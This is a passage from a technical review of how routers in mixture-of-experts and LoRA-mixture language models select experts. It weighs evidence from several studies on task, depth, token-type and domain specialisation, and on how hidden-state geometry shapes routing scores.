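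Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, do compare routing with and without labels, in a tiny one-layer model with full-size experts. The model learns artificial sentences about facts. Each task is a relation from a public knowledge base, such as the country in which a place lies, with five sentence templates and 200 pairs of names. They trained the model on prediction alone, with an added load-balancing loss, or with an added task-router loss:

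L = −(1/N) Σ log pₓ

N is the number of tokens, and pₓ is the probability the router gives to the expert assigned to token x's task. The loss is 0 when pₓ is 1 for every token, and log 7, or about 1.95, when the router gives seven experts equal probability.

With 20 tasks and seven experts, training with the task-router loss sent most of each task's tokens to one expert. Training on prediction alone or with load balancing produced no clear correspondence between tasks and experts. Accuracy was similar, at 91.2 per cent with the task-router loss, 89.6 per cent with prediction alone and 90.1 per cent with load balancing. A model with a single expert still reached 87.6 per cent, so in this experiment the model could learn the tasks almost as well without dividing them among experts.

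Nandakumar and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model can have one expert per task and still predict valid next words with arbitrarily small error. They build the model by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training would produce this split. In this model, one attention head extracts the sentence template and another extracts the subject, and the router uses only the template. The router can therefore distinguish tasks only once their wording differs. Two of the paper's example templates, "… is in …" and "… is spoken widely in …", both continue with "is" after the subject, and at that point a router that ignores the subject can't tell the tasks apart.

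### Subjects the router has not seen

A router trained on labelled domains may have learned only to recognise those datasets. One way to check is to log its choices on new material. In *SAMoRA*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added eight LoRA experts to the attention matrices of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the model on nine commonsense reasoning tasks. They then recorded its routing on six subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam not used in training.

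The experts in SAMoRA share one matrix A, as in HydraLoRA. The router compares the compressed input, Ax, with a trainable key vector for each expert and gives more weight to experts whose keys point in a similar direction. An additional loss keeps each key close to an average of the rows of that expert's matrix B. Shi and colleagues compared this router with a standard one, a small neural network, leaving the rest of the architecture unchanged. The standard router sent nearly everything to expert 5 on all six subjects, while SAMoRA's router used several experts, in proportions that varied with the subject.

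Part of this contrast follows from how the two routers compute their scores. SAMoRA's similarity scores lie between −1 and 1, and the router divides them by 0.8 before softmax, so no expert can have more than about 12 times the weight of another. With eight experts, the highest possible weight is 0.64. A standard router has no such limit. But one expert could still always rank first under this limit, so it can't fully explain a difference in how often the routers select each expert. The published training objective also has no load-balancing loss to keep the standard router from favouring one expert.

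The varied selections suggest that SAMoRA's router responds to something in the new subjects, possibly just their vocabulary. A random-router baseline would help show how much of the variation is learned. Shi and colleagues do not report whether the varied routing improved answers on these six subjects. On a separate set of seven language tasks, with Qwen3-8B and three experts, replacing the router with the standard one lowered the average score from 89.98 to 89.36.

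### Lower and upper layers

Studies of depth have asked whether a layer relies on task-specific or shared experts, and how many experts it uses. *Collaborative Multi-LoRA Experts with Achievement-based Multi-Tasks Loss for Unified Multimodal Information Extraction* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first question. Its model, C-LoRAE, extracts named entities, relations and events from texts with pictures. It adds LoRA experts to the linear layers of FLAN-T5-large, a language model that is given the images as well as the text. Each of the three tasks has its own expert, and all three share a universal expert.

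The gate in C-LoRAE has a narrower choice than most routers because the task label determines which task-specific expert is available. The gate only divides each token's weight between that expert and the universal one. Yuan and colleagues examined this division at layers 0, 1, 11, 12, 22 and 23. For all three tasks, the lowest layers tended to use the task-specific expert and the highest layers the universal expert. In the middle and upper layers, relation and event extraction relied more on their own experts than entity recognition did.

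Models trained with only one kind of expert differed between tasks in the same way. On the three entity datasets, the universal expert alone scored 74.5, 87.8 and 88.1, against 72.9, 85.2 and 82.3 for task-specific experts alone. On the two relation datasets, the task-specific experts scored higher, with 85.8 and 81.2 against 82.1 and 74.9 for the universal expert. These results support the gate's preference by task, but they do not test the trend with depth, because each comparison changed the experts at every layer.

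The trend also may not reflect a move from task-specific to general processing. C-LoRAE's training objective includes a term that increases the information shared between the outputs of the universal expert and each task-specific expert, so the two kinds of expert may do partly the same work. The universal expert can also still respond differently to each task because its input differs. The six layers are also a small sample. Layers 11 and 12 behaved alike, but layers 0 and 1 had distinct patterns for each type of data.

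Yang and colleagues measured how many experts each layer uses in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with full-size experts, after adapting it with MoE²-LoRA. All 26 adapted layers share a pool of 256 LoRA experts of rank 16, and each layer selects six for every token. On 300 maths problems, the effective expert count was about 49 in the shallowest layers and 15 in the deepest. The minimum is 6, which occurs when a layer uses the same six experts equally for every token, so the deepest layers reused a fairly small set of experts.

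Most LoRA experts in this pool were active mainly in a band of neighbouring layers. Yang and colleagues support this with a rank correlation of 0.92 between an expert's average layer, weighted by how often each layer selects it, and the layer that selects it most. Both numbers come from the same usage profile, so they will tend to be close whenever the profile has a single peak. The correlation is evidence that experts have preferred depths, but it doesn't show how narrow the bands are. The plot of selection frequencies by layer is more direct evidence. The pattern also appeared with pools of 128 and 512 experts and on code.

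Similar inputs may explain why neighbouring layers share experts. In the base model without LoRA, the outputs of adjacent expert blocks had an average similarity of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for blocks at least ten layers apart. Some of the change with depth may also come from the base model's own routing. MoE²-LoRA's router takes the logits of the base model's router and a compressed hidden state as input, and in all 26 layers its choices followed the base routing more closely than an independent LoRA router's did.

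The findings for C-LoRAE and MoE²-LoRA are compatible, but neither confirms the other. C-LoRAE's gate always divides the weight between the same two experts for a given task, so it can't show a decline from 49 experts to 15. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on maths and code separately, so the small set of experts in the deepest layers could be specific to maths or useful for any text. Telling these apart would require training a single pool on several tasks and checking whether each layer selects the same experts for all of them.

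### Does a harder token receive more experts?

The number of experts can also vary from token to token. Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LD-MoLE*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B with eight LoRA experts of rank 8 for each adapted matrix. Instead of selecting a fixed number of experts, their router computes the gate weights as:

gᵢ = max(0, (sᵢ − t) / (1 − c))

Here sᵢ is an expert's logit, and t is a threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1, which means at least one expert is always active. A small network predicts the sparsity factor c, which is always below 1, from the token's hidden state. With the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the earlier example, setting c to 0 gives all the weight to one expert. Setting it to −1 activates two experts, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and setting it to −3 activates three, with weights of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08.

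In LD-MoLE, lower layers activated more experts per token than higher layers. The same trend appeared with a different router that sets negative logits to zero. With that router, the average in some upper layers fell below one, so some tokens there received no LoRA update. MoE²-LoRA also shows a decline towards higher layers, but it always activates six experts per token, and the decline is in the variety of experts used over many tokens.

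Zhuang and colleagues interpret the use of more experts as extra capacity for harder tokens. Their evidence is a plot of the 200 most common tokens, in which the more frequent ones activated fewer experts on average. But frequency is a poor measure of difficulty. Many of the most frequent tokens belong to the prompts and recur in nearly every example, and the training loss counts only errors on the answers. These tokens could activate fewer experts because their position and context are fixed. A direct test would compare tokens of similar frequency to determine whether those with higher prediction error activate more experts.

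Under the formula, many experts can also be active because the router scores them almost equally. With c at 0, the logits 2, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 activate all four experts, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, whereas the more widely spaced logits above activate only one. The number of active experts therefore depends on how close the logits are as well as on the predicted sparsity factor. A high number in the lower layers also doesn't show that those layers need more experts, since MoLA found that experts in lower layers tend to resemble one another.

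The accuracy results give limited support to the idea that the number of experts matters. With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 84.56 when the sparsity factor was predicted, and 83.66, 83.50 and 83.35 when it was fixed at 0.5, −1 and −10. The fixed factors gave similar accuracy even though, for the same logits, they produce weights ranging from very concentrated to nearly even, but the router could have compensated by learning different logits. The strongest penalty Zhuang and colleagues applied for using more than two experts reduced the average to 83.11. Letting the number of experts vary therefore helped a little, but these averages don't show that the benefit came from difficult tokens.

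### Learned and assigned specialisation

A selection ratio is evidence of learned specialisation only for the part that the designers left open, which differs among these six designs.

| Design | What the designers fixed | What the router had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Mixer (Li, Song and colleagues) | the task each expert first trained on | which trained experts to use for a token |
| Mixture-of-LoRAs (Feng and colleagues) | each expert's domain and the correct choice for each text | how to recognise the domain |
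| C-LoRAE (Yuan and colleagues) | the task-specific expert available for each input | how to divide weight between it and the universal expert |
| SAMoRA (Shi and colleagues) | no task for any expert | which experts to use for which inputs |
| MoE²-LoRA (Yang and colleagues) | a shared pool and access to the base router's logits | which experts to use at each layer |
| LD-MoLE (Zhuang and colleagues) | no task for any expert | which experts to use, and how many |

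Specialisation in LoRA-Mixer is partly assigned and partly learned. Its experts had different tasks from the start, but the router's loss did not link tasks to experts, so the higher weight on the relevant experts shows that the router learned to find useful adapters. In C-LoRAE, the choice of which experts are task-specific was not learned, but the lower layers' preference for them was, because no label determined how any layer divided weight among the experts.

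The depth patterns in MoE²-LoRA and LD-MoLE are also learned, since their designers didn't assign experts to particular depths or set a different number for each layer, but these patterns concern layers rather than tasks. Of these six designs, only SAMoRA compares experts that began without assigned roles across subjects. It covers six subjects and doesn't separate their content from their vocabulary.

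## Selection by token type, and what experts specialise in

Every subject has its own vocabulary, so a router that responds only to certain words can appear to respond to the subject. Following a single type of token through the layers is one way to check whether this is happening.

### Numbers in a mixture of LoRA experts

In *MoELoRA*, Luo, Lei and colleagues (2024) traced number tokens through a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on maths word problems. The model had eight LoRA experts of rank 4, and the router selected two per token. In the layers they plotted, a few experts received many of the number tokens. The tokens "2" and "4" went mainly to particular experts in early layers but were spread more evenly in later ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this change to the context that attention adds at each layer.

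This explanation is plausible, but an even spread of number tokens across experts doesn't show that the later routers route without regard to a number's role in the problem. A "2" may count apples in one problem and form part of a price in another. If a later router sends the 2s that count apples to one expert and the 2s in prices to another, each with high probability, a plot of all the 2s together will still look even.

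Luo and colleagues also show the trace only as plots, without counts, and they don't plot other tokens as a baseline. They report that some experts were busier than others overall, so an expert's large share of the numbers may only reflect its large share of all tokens. They attribute the imbalance to word frequency. In the development set of one benchmark, the most common token appears 748 times and the hundredth most common only 14 times. But word frequency would cause this imbalance only if the routers tend to send identical tokens to the same expert, which the trace was supposed to establish.

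Luo and colleagues wanted the trace to show that adding a contrastive loss to training had made routing less random. The loss pulls the outputs of each expert together and pushes the outputs of different experts apart. Removing it lowered average maths accuracy from 67.0 to 64.0, but they show no trace for the model without it, so its effect on routing is unknown. An expert could also satisfy the loss by adding much the same vector to every token it receives, even if those tokens have nothing in common.

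Finally, they describe the favoured experts as excelling at numbers, which is a claim about what the experts compute. Testing it would require an intervention, such as removing one of these experts and checking whether arithmetic degrades more than other abilities.

### Syntax in models with full-size experts

Mixtral has eight full-size experts per layer. Jiang and colleagues counted how often the router chose each expert at the first, middle and last layers on parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources. The distributions were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated maths problems.

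Individual tokens had clearer patterns. The words "self" in Python code and "Question" in English each often went through the same expert. So did the spaces that indent code, particularly at the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues note that hidden states at these layers are closely related to the model's input and output vocabularies.

They also found that neighbouring tokens often share an expert. If the router chose at random and used all eight experts equally, two consecutive tokens would have the same top-ranked expert 12.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 14 to 15 per cent at the first layer for every type of text, but 24 to 28 per cent at the middle layer. Uneven use of the experts would also raise this figure. With random selection, the probability of a repeat is Σ fᵢ², where fᵢ is the share of tokens for which expert i ranks first. For that sum to reach 25 per cent, use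 would have to be as uneven as if only four experts shared all the tokens equally.

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais tested the link to syntax more systematically in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024). They ran 5,000 English sentences through six models with full-size experts and labelled each token with its word's part of speech. For each part of speech, they measured the share of its tokens that went to the k experts that received the most. In Phi-3.5-MoE this share averaged 48 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if tokens were spread evenly across the experts. At one layer it reached 85 per cent for punctuation.

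Part of this excess could come from experts that receive many tokens of every part of speech, because the comparison is with even use of all experts. Antoine and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the mix of parts of speech that each expert received with the mix in the whole text. The average difference, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 if the two mixes are identical), ranged from 0.21 in DBRX to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE. The experts therefore received different mixes, but it is hard to judge whether the differences are large because the measure has no upper limit.

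Antoine and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts a token's part of speech from its routing path alone. For Mixtral, the input was a list of 64 expert numbers, two for each of 32 layers. The probe's accuracy ranged from 0.75 for OLMoE to 0.89 for Phi-3.5-MoE, compared with 0.91 for a rule that gives each word its most common part of speech.

The path clearly carries information about syntax, but the probe may label tokens correctly just by recognising words. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe that has learned the usual path of "the" can label it correctly without having learned what determiners have in common. Antoine and colleagues made this easier by splitting the training and test data by token, so the same word could appear in both, and even two pieces of one word could be separated. A stricter test would keep all occurrences of some words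 out of training, or compare words such as "run" when used as nouns and as verbs.

### Domain specialists or a shared core

Research on full-size experts has produced several rival accounts of specialisation. The simplest is that each expert handles a domain such as law or biology. The differences between domains reported in *OLMoE* support this account, but Mixtral selects experts in similar proportions across domains, which is evidence against it.

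In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, which selects four of 32 experts, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. The result is 1 if the router selects the expert as often on that source as on the whole collection. Most values were close to 1 at early, middle and late layers, although the router selected a few experts much more often on sources such as GitHub or ArXiv. This is evidence against specialisation by source, but experts could still specialise in a domain, such as legal language, that may appear in several sources.

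Even a strong preference doesn't make an expert a specialist in the ordinary sense. If 1 per cent of a collection is Spanish and the router selects an expert five times as often on Spanish as on text in general, only 5 per cent of that expert's tokens are Spanish. Lasy and colleagues likewise point out that when studies find an expert for a language or a task, the expert takes part in it but may also do much else.

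In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of experts, the "Standing Committee", receives most of the routing weight in every domain. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, all with full-size experts, on the 57 subjects of MMLU, which they grouped into nine domains. For each question they recorded the router's probabilities at the last token, then averaged them by domain. An expert was a candidate for the committee if it ranked in the top k in more than 80 per cent of the domains. They kept every candidate that no other candidate beat on both average rank and stability of rank.

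In the highlighted layers, committees of two to five experts held between 30 and 70.5 per cent of the total probability. Different domains also had similar top-k sets, with an average overlap (experts in both sets divided by experts in either) of about 0.87 in all three models. In a model that selects eight experts, two domains therefore typically share seven or eight.

However, reading the router only at the last token may explain much of this. The questions are all multiple-choice, so their last tokens probably play a similar role in every subject. A load-balancing loss would penalise such concentration if it held for most tokens, so the committee may appear only just before an answer.

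Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages and again found small committees, but with mostly different members. Of the 14 layers they list, eight have one expert in common between the exam and web committees, and six have none. Random committees of the same sizes would share only about one expert across all 14 layers, so some experts do recur across the two kinds of text. Membership also depends on k. When they lowered k from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39 per cent of the committee members remained.

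Wang, Xu and colleagues found that, across domains, routers repeatedly sent question marks and words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" to committee members. The routers spread technical terms over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee controls grammar and reasoning. The evidence for grammar is better, because a router can send "suppose" to an expert without that expert doing any reasoning.

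They also masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, which cut MMLU accuracy from 39 per cent to 12, 9 or 3 per cent, depending on the layer. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. These experts therefore matter at those layers, but without a control that masks other experts of similar weight, we can't tell whether the committee matters more than they do.

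### Narrow tasks

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that full-size experts perform narrow tasks. For instance, one expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

They look for text in which an expert has a large effect, not just text for which the router selects it. They measure the effect as the expert's gate weight multiplied by the length of its output vector. A language model receives the 20 passages with the largest effect, along with the words that the expert's output makes more likely, and writes a one-sentence label. A language model then uses the label to distinguish ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which it was not.

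The score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the chosen passages are correct) with recall (how many of the correct passages are chosen):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most of the several hundred experts scored above 0.8, but answering "active" every time would score 0.67 on this test, because half the passages are positive.

Herbst and colleagues then tested the labels for 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for idioms should become active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. On sentences written to fit its label, the expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a low place on that list shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The comparison with control sentences is more informative,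 because the router left the expert out about 80 per cent of the time on those sentences. The test supports using the labels to predict routing. However, Herbst and colleagues measured an expert's contribution by calculating how its output affects the score of the expected word, and did not remove the expert to see whether the prediction changed.

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation in the tokens an expert receives and in the words its output promotes. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. In the late layers, the difference in promoted words rose sharply, especially with 5,000 clusters. They take the higher score with fine clusters as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But merging clusters can never increase this kind of score, so a broad specialist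 will generally score higher with fine clusters too. The rise in late layers is better evidence that experts come to promote different words.

### Many unrelated features

A label based on an expert's 20 strongest passages may describe its most prominent role and miss the rest. Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts serve many unrelated purposes. Their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into simpler parts.

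A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a combination of features, most of them switched off:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂z + b₁

Here z lists the strengths of the features, and TopK keeps the largest and sets the others to zero. The second line rebuilds the hidden state from the remaining features. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the result, x̂, as close as possible to x. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active for each token. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. One feature responds to words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister".

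RouterInterp first finds the features that lead the router to select an expert. It computes the expert's margin, which is its logit minus the score it must beat to be in the top k. If the logit is 1.3 and the score to beat is 1.0, the margin is 0.3. It then estimates how much the margin would fall without each active feature. A feature that contributes 0.5 was decisive, because the margin would have been −0.2 without it. The method ranks a feature highly if it contributes more when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't, and assigns each feature to at most one expert.

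For each of an expert's top 45 features, RouterInterp collects passages in which the feature is active, some where the router selects the expert and some where it does not. A language model compares the two sets and describes when the router selects the expert.

To check that the features carry the relevant information, Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict its selection from all the active features. At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 was 0.73, against 0.30 for a prediction from the token alone. F1 ranged from 0.44 at layer 16 to 0.79 at layer 20, and was lowest where the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden states worst. At layer 12, it fell to 0.27 when they kept only the eight strongest features per token. Selection therefore depends on many features, although these could all belong to a single domain.

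They checked whether each expert's features were related. They took the 20 most predictive features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 at the last layer of OLMoE. They expected a pure domain expert's features to fall into one cluster, while random assignment would give 16.6.

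Requiring a domain expert to cover only one cluster is very strict. Since gpt-oss-20b selects four of its 32 experts for each token, an average expert receives an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common, even a clean division by domain could give each expert about six clusters. The observed 11.3 is about midway between six and 16.6, so the experts are mixed but far from random. According to the descriptions, one expert at layer 12 covers injuries, punctuation in code, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

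Lasy and colleagues scored the descriptions on a harder test than Herbst and colleagues used. Only 15 of every 100 passages were positive, so answering "active" every time would score 0.26. These are the average F1 scores over the layers they tested:

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the expert's strongest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
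| Sparse autoencoder features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

A score of 0.49 is a clear improvement over token statistics, but still leaves many errors. In a version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, the router had selected the expert for fewer than half of the passages that the description picked out.

The table also helps to explain the disagreement with Herbst and colleagues, whose labels scored above 0.8 in their own test. Their positive passages were those on which the expert had its strongest effect, whereas Lasy and colleagues also included ordinary selections. For 19 per cent of the OLMoE experts, labels from Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero on the second test. Both results could be correct, because an expert could have its strongest effect on LaTeX brackets and still process many other tokens.

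### Single experts and whole paths

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) agree that single experts have mixed roles, but argue that a token's path through the experts in several layers has a consistent meaning. They recorded the top-ranked expert at each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, then grouped the tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

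Some of this consistency is to be expected. Nine choices among 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens on the same path must be similar enough for nine routers in a row to send both to the same expert.

Ye and colleagues tested what the routers add by splitting each hidden state into the part that affects a router's logits and the part that doesn't. The second part is at right angles to every row of the router's weights. In gpt-oss-20b, the first part covers at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions. They grouped tokens by each part and by the whole hidden state, using 32 clusters at each of the nine layers.

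An automatic rater found at least 95 per cent of the groups interpretable in all three cases, so interpretability doesn't distinguish the part of the hidden state that the router reads. However, in samples of ten tokens, groups based on that part contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the part the router doesn't read and 1.4 for the whole hidden state. Groups based on the part the router reads contained different words with related uses, while the other groups mostly contained repetitions of the same token.

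In all six models studied, information about language, token identity and position lay mostly in the part the router doesn't read, especially in the middle layers. The part it does read held more of this information in the earliest and final layers, which fits Jiang and colleagues' observations of Mixtral. But 32 dimensions will probably hold less information about almost anything than the other 2,848, so a random set of 32 dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

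Routers can also send identical tokens to different experts depending on context. Ye and colleagues followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found distinct paths for colons that declare a type in code, introduce a list or separate hours from minutes. However, type declarations occur only in code, so the routers may have been responding to code in general rather than to the colon's function. Comparing the colons with other punctuation in the same texts would help to distinguish these explanations.

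*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a similar example with the word "bank". The experts selected for "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" overlapped by 14 per cent at two routing steps and 33 per cent at a third. Comparing two sentences that both mention river banks would show how much overlap to expect when the meaning stays the same.

### What carries over to four or eight LoRA experts

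The newer accounts are based mainly on models with 32 to 128 full-size experts per layer, but a counting argument from Lasy and colleagues applies to mixtures of any size. The accounts of domain specialists and of unrelated features make different predictions only if there are more categories than experts, because some experts must then take several categories, which may be similar or unrelated. The predictions are the same if there are as many categories as experts, since each expert can take one, or if there are fewer, since some experts will then share a category or go unused.

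Whether each expert in a LoRA mixture specialises in one category depends on what counts as a category. With eight tasks and eight LoRA experts, as in Feng and colleagues' Mixture-of-LoRAs, each expert can have its own task, and the accounts of specialisation agree. But each task contains many smaller categories, such as digits, names, units and question words, so eight experts can't have one each. In a jointly trained mixture, "expert 3 does maths" may be a fair description at the task level, even if the same expert also handles dates in medical notes.

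Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts might take unrelated categories. One is that categories that rarely occur together, such as injuries and diodes, can share an expert without interfering with each other. This may apply less to LoRA experts. A full-size expert can use its many internal neurons to treat the two categories differently, while a LoRA expert of rank 4 reduces its input to four numbers. The LoRA expert may do better with categories that need a similar correction, but this conjecture needs testing.

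The other reason is that load balancing in small batches can spread a single subject over all the experts, which may have happened to the LoRA-Mixer router trained with load balancing alone. This seems unlikely to be the main cause in OLMoE, which trained on batches of 4 million tokens, but it matters more in LoRA fine-tuning, where batches can be very small.

A shared core of experts is harder to detect in a small mixture. If a router picks two of four experts at random for each of two domains, the average overlap is 0.39, compared with 0.07 for eight of 64. It is also unclear whether LoRA experts need such a core. The frozen model already handles ordinary grammar, but fine-tuning often teaches an answer format that all the tasks share, and a few experts could specialise in that.

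The argument for studying paths carries over more directly. A linear router for four LoRA experts reads at most four dimensions of the hidden state, and at most three of those affect the choice, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Each choice is therefore coarse, but nine such layers allow 262,144 top-1 paths, so the full path could distinguish uses of a token that each layer alone mixes together. Testing this in MoELoRA would mean grouping the 2s by path and checking whether the groups match the number's different roles in the problems.

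## How training and hidden states shape the router's scores

A router's only information about a token's subject or part of speech comes from the hidden state. Any pattern in its scores must therefore come from how the hidden states are arranged and from the router's trained weights. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the arrangement of the hidden states explains most of the pattern. They studied models with full-size experts, but their mathematical argument holds for any linear router, including one that scores LoRA experts.

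### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Write R for the router matrix, with one row per expert, and h for a token's hidden state, so that the logits are Rh. For two tokens, the difference between their logits depends only on the difference d between their hidden states:

Rh₁ − Rh₂ = R(h₁ − h₂) = Rd

A matrix can lengthen a vector only by a limited factor. If ‖R‖ is the largest such factor for R, then:

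|Rd| ≤ ‖R‖ · |d|

As two hidden states approach each other, their logits must do so too. This bound can be needlessly high, because R may have its largest effect in a direction in which real hidden states hardly differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore split d into two parts. The first, d₁, lies in the r directions that account for most of the length of the hidden states in a sample of text, and d₂ is the remainder. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so:

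|Rd| ≤ ‖R₁‖ · |d₁| + |Rd₂|

Here ‖R₁‖ is the largest factor by which R lengthens a vector within the r main directions. If those directions cover nearly all the variation, the last term is small, and two tokens that are close in the main directions have similar logits. The router will usually select the same experts for both, unless some experts are so nearly tied that a small change in the logits alters the selection.

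Tokens with very different hidden states can share experts too. Take hidden states of only three numbers and a router for two experts whose rows are (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0):

| Token | Hidden state | Logits | Top expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 0) | 1, −1 | 1 |
| B | (5, 1, 4) | 1, −1 | 1 |
| C | (5, −1, 0) | −1, 1 | 2 |

A and B are 4 apart but have identical logits, because they differ only in the third number, which has zero weight in the router. A and C are only 2 apart but go to different experts. Real routers leave out far more of the hidden state. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the logits depend on at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions. The abstract of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* says that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but A and B show that they are not necessary.

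The paper's measurements agree with the example. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with close hidden states had close logits, while pairs with distant hidden states had logits that were sometimes close and sometimes far apart. They also compared whole texts, using 100 web pages and 100 mathematical documents. Texts with similar average hidden states used the experts in similar proportions, and a web page and a mathematical document typically had less similar hidden states than two texts from the same source. A router can therefore favour different experts for mathematics simply because the model represents mathematical text differently.

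The bound on differences between logits is less useful for predicting exactly which experts are selected. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences were far below the limit. Small components of the hidden state also affect which experts fill the lower ranks. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens. So in a model that selects six or eight experts, part of every routing log depends on details that a broad description of the hidden states leaves out.

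### Patterns that resist a human reading

If experts had roles that a person could name, a model should select mostly the same experts for two solutions to the same mathematics problem. To test this, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems, and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models selected when processing them. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that covered 80 per cent of the selections. They then measured the overlap between pairs of sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either.

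Solutions overlapped by about 60 per cent when different models solved the same problem, and by about as much when one model solved different problems. Repeated attempts by one model at the same problem overlapped far more. This pattern held at every layer.

The figure of 60 per cent is hard to judge alone. If a model used all its experts equally, covering 80 per cent of the selections would take 80 per cent of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by two thirds. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Changing the writer altered the routing about as much as changing the problem. The problem may still affect routing, because the comparison across problems kept the writer the same. Pairs that differ in both writer and problem would show how much a shared problem adds to the overlap. All the texts were competition mathematics, so routing could still differ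 greatly between mathematics and, say, law.

Routing on the prompt also predicted routing on the answer poorly. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of related requests. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked about one concept in plain or mathematical language, and a third asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt routing did not indicate which pairs would diverge. Shared wording may explain some of the initial similarity, since such requests can differ by only a few words.

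In gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts can use similar experts. A difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts in the later layers, and their routing diverged only as the model wrote its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts about four topics but rose substantially on texts that included answers, so the discarded experts mattered once generation began.

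They suggest that the last layers are already preparing the start of the answer, which in gpt-oss-20b is nearly the same for every prompt ("We need to…"). Consistent with this, ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable convergence, and removing the standard chat formatting from the input reduced the convergence in gpt-oss-20b. The same effect could contribute to the "Standing Committee" that Wang, Xu and colleagues found by reading the router at the last token of multiple-choice questions.

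When a LoRA mixture is fine-tuned with the loss computed only on answer tokens, the routing of prompt tokens affects the loss only indirectly, through the information later tokens draw from them. This is another reason to separate prompt and answer tokens in the router logs.

### How much the router itself has to learn

If the hidden states already separate tokens in a useful way, a learned router may add little. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) tested this in *Self-Routing* by removing the router matrix. In a layer with eight full-size experts, they used eight of the hidden state's 768 numbers directly as the logits. They trained a small GPT-2-based language model this way from scratch, with two experts per token and no load-balancing loss. For comparison, they trained models with a learned router, a fixed random router matrix, and new random logits at every pass.

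| Source of the logits | HellaSwag accuracy (%) | PIQA accuracy (%) | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 38.5 | 65.6 | 19.3 | 26.7 |
| Eight numbers of the hidden state | 39.0 | 67.4 | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| Fixed random matrix | 38.9 | 65.9 | 20.1 | 27.0 |
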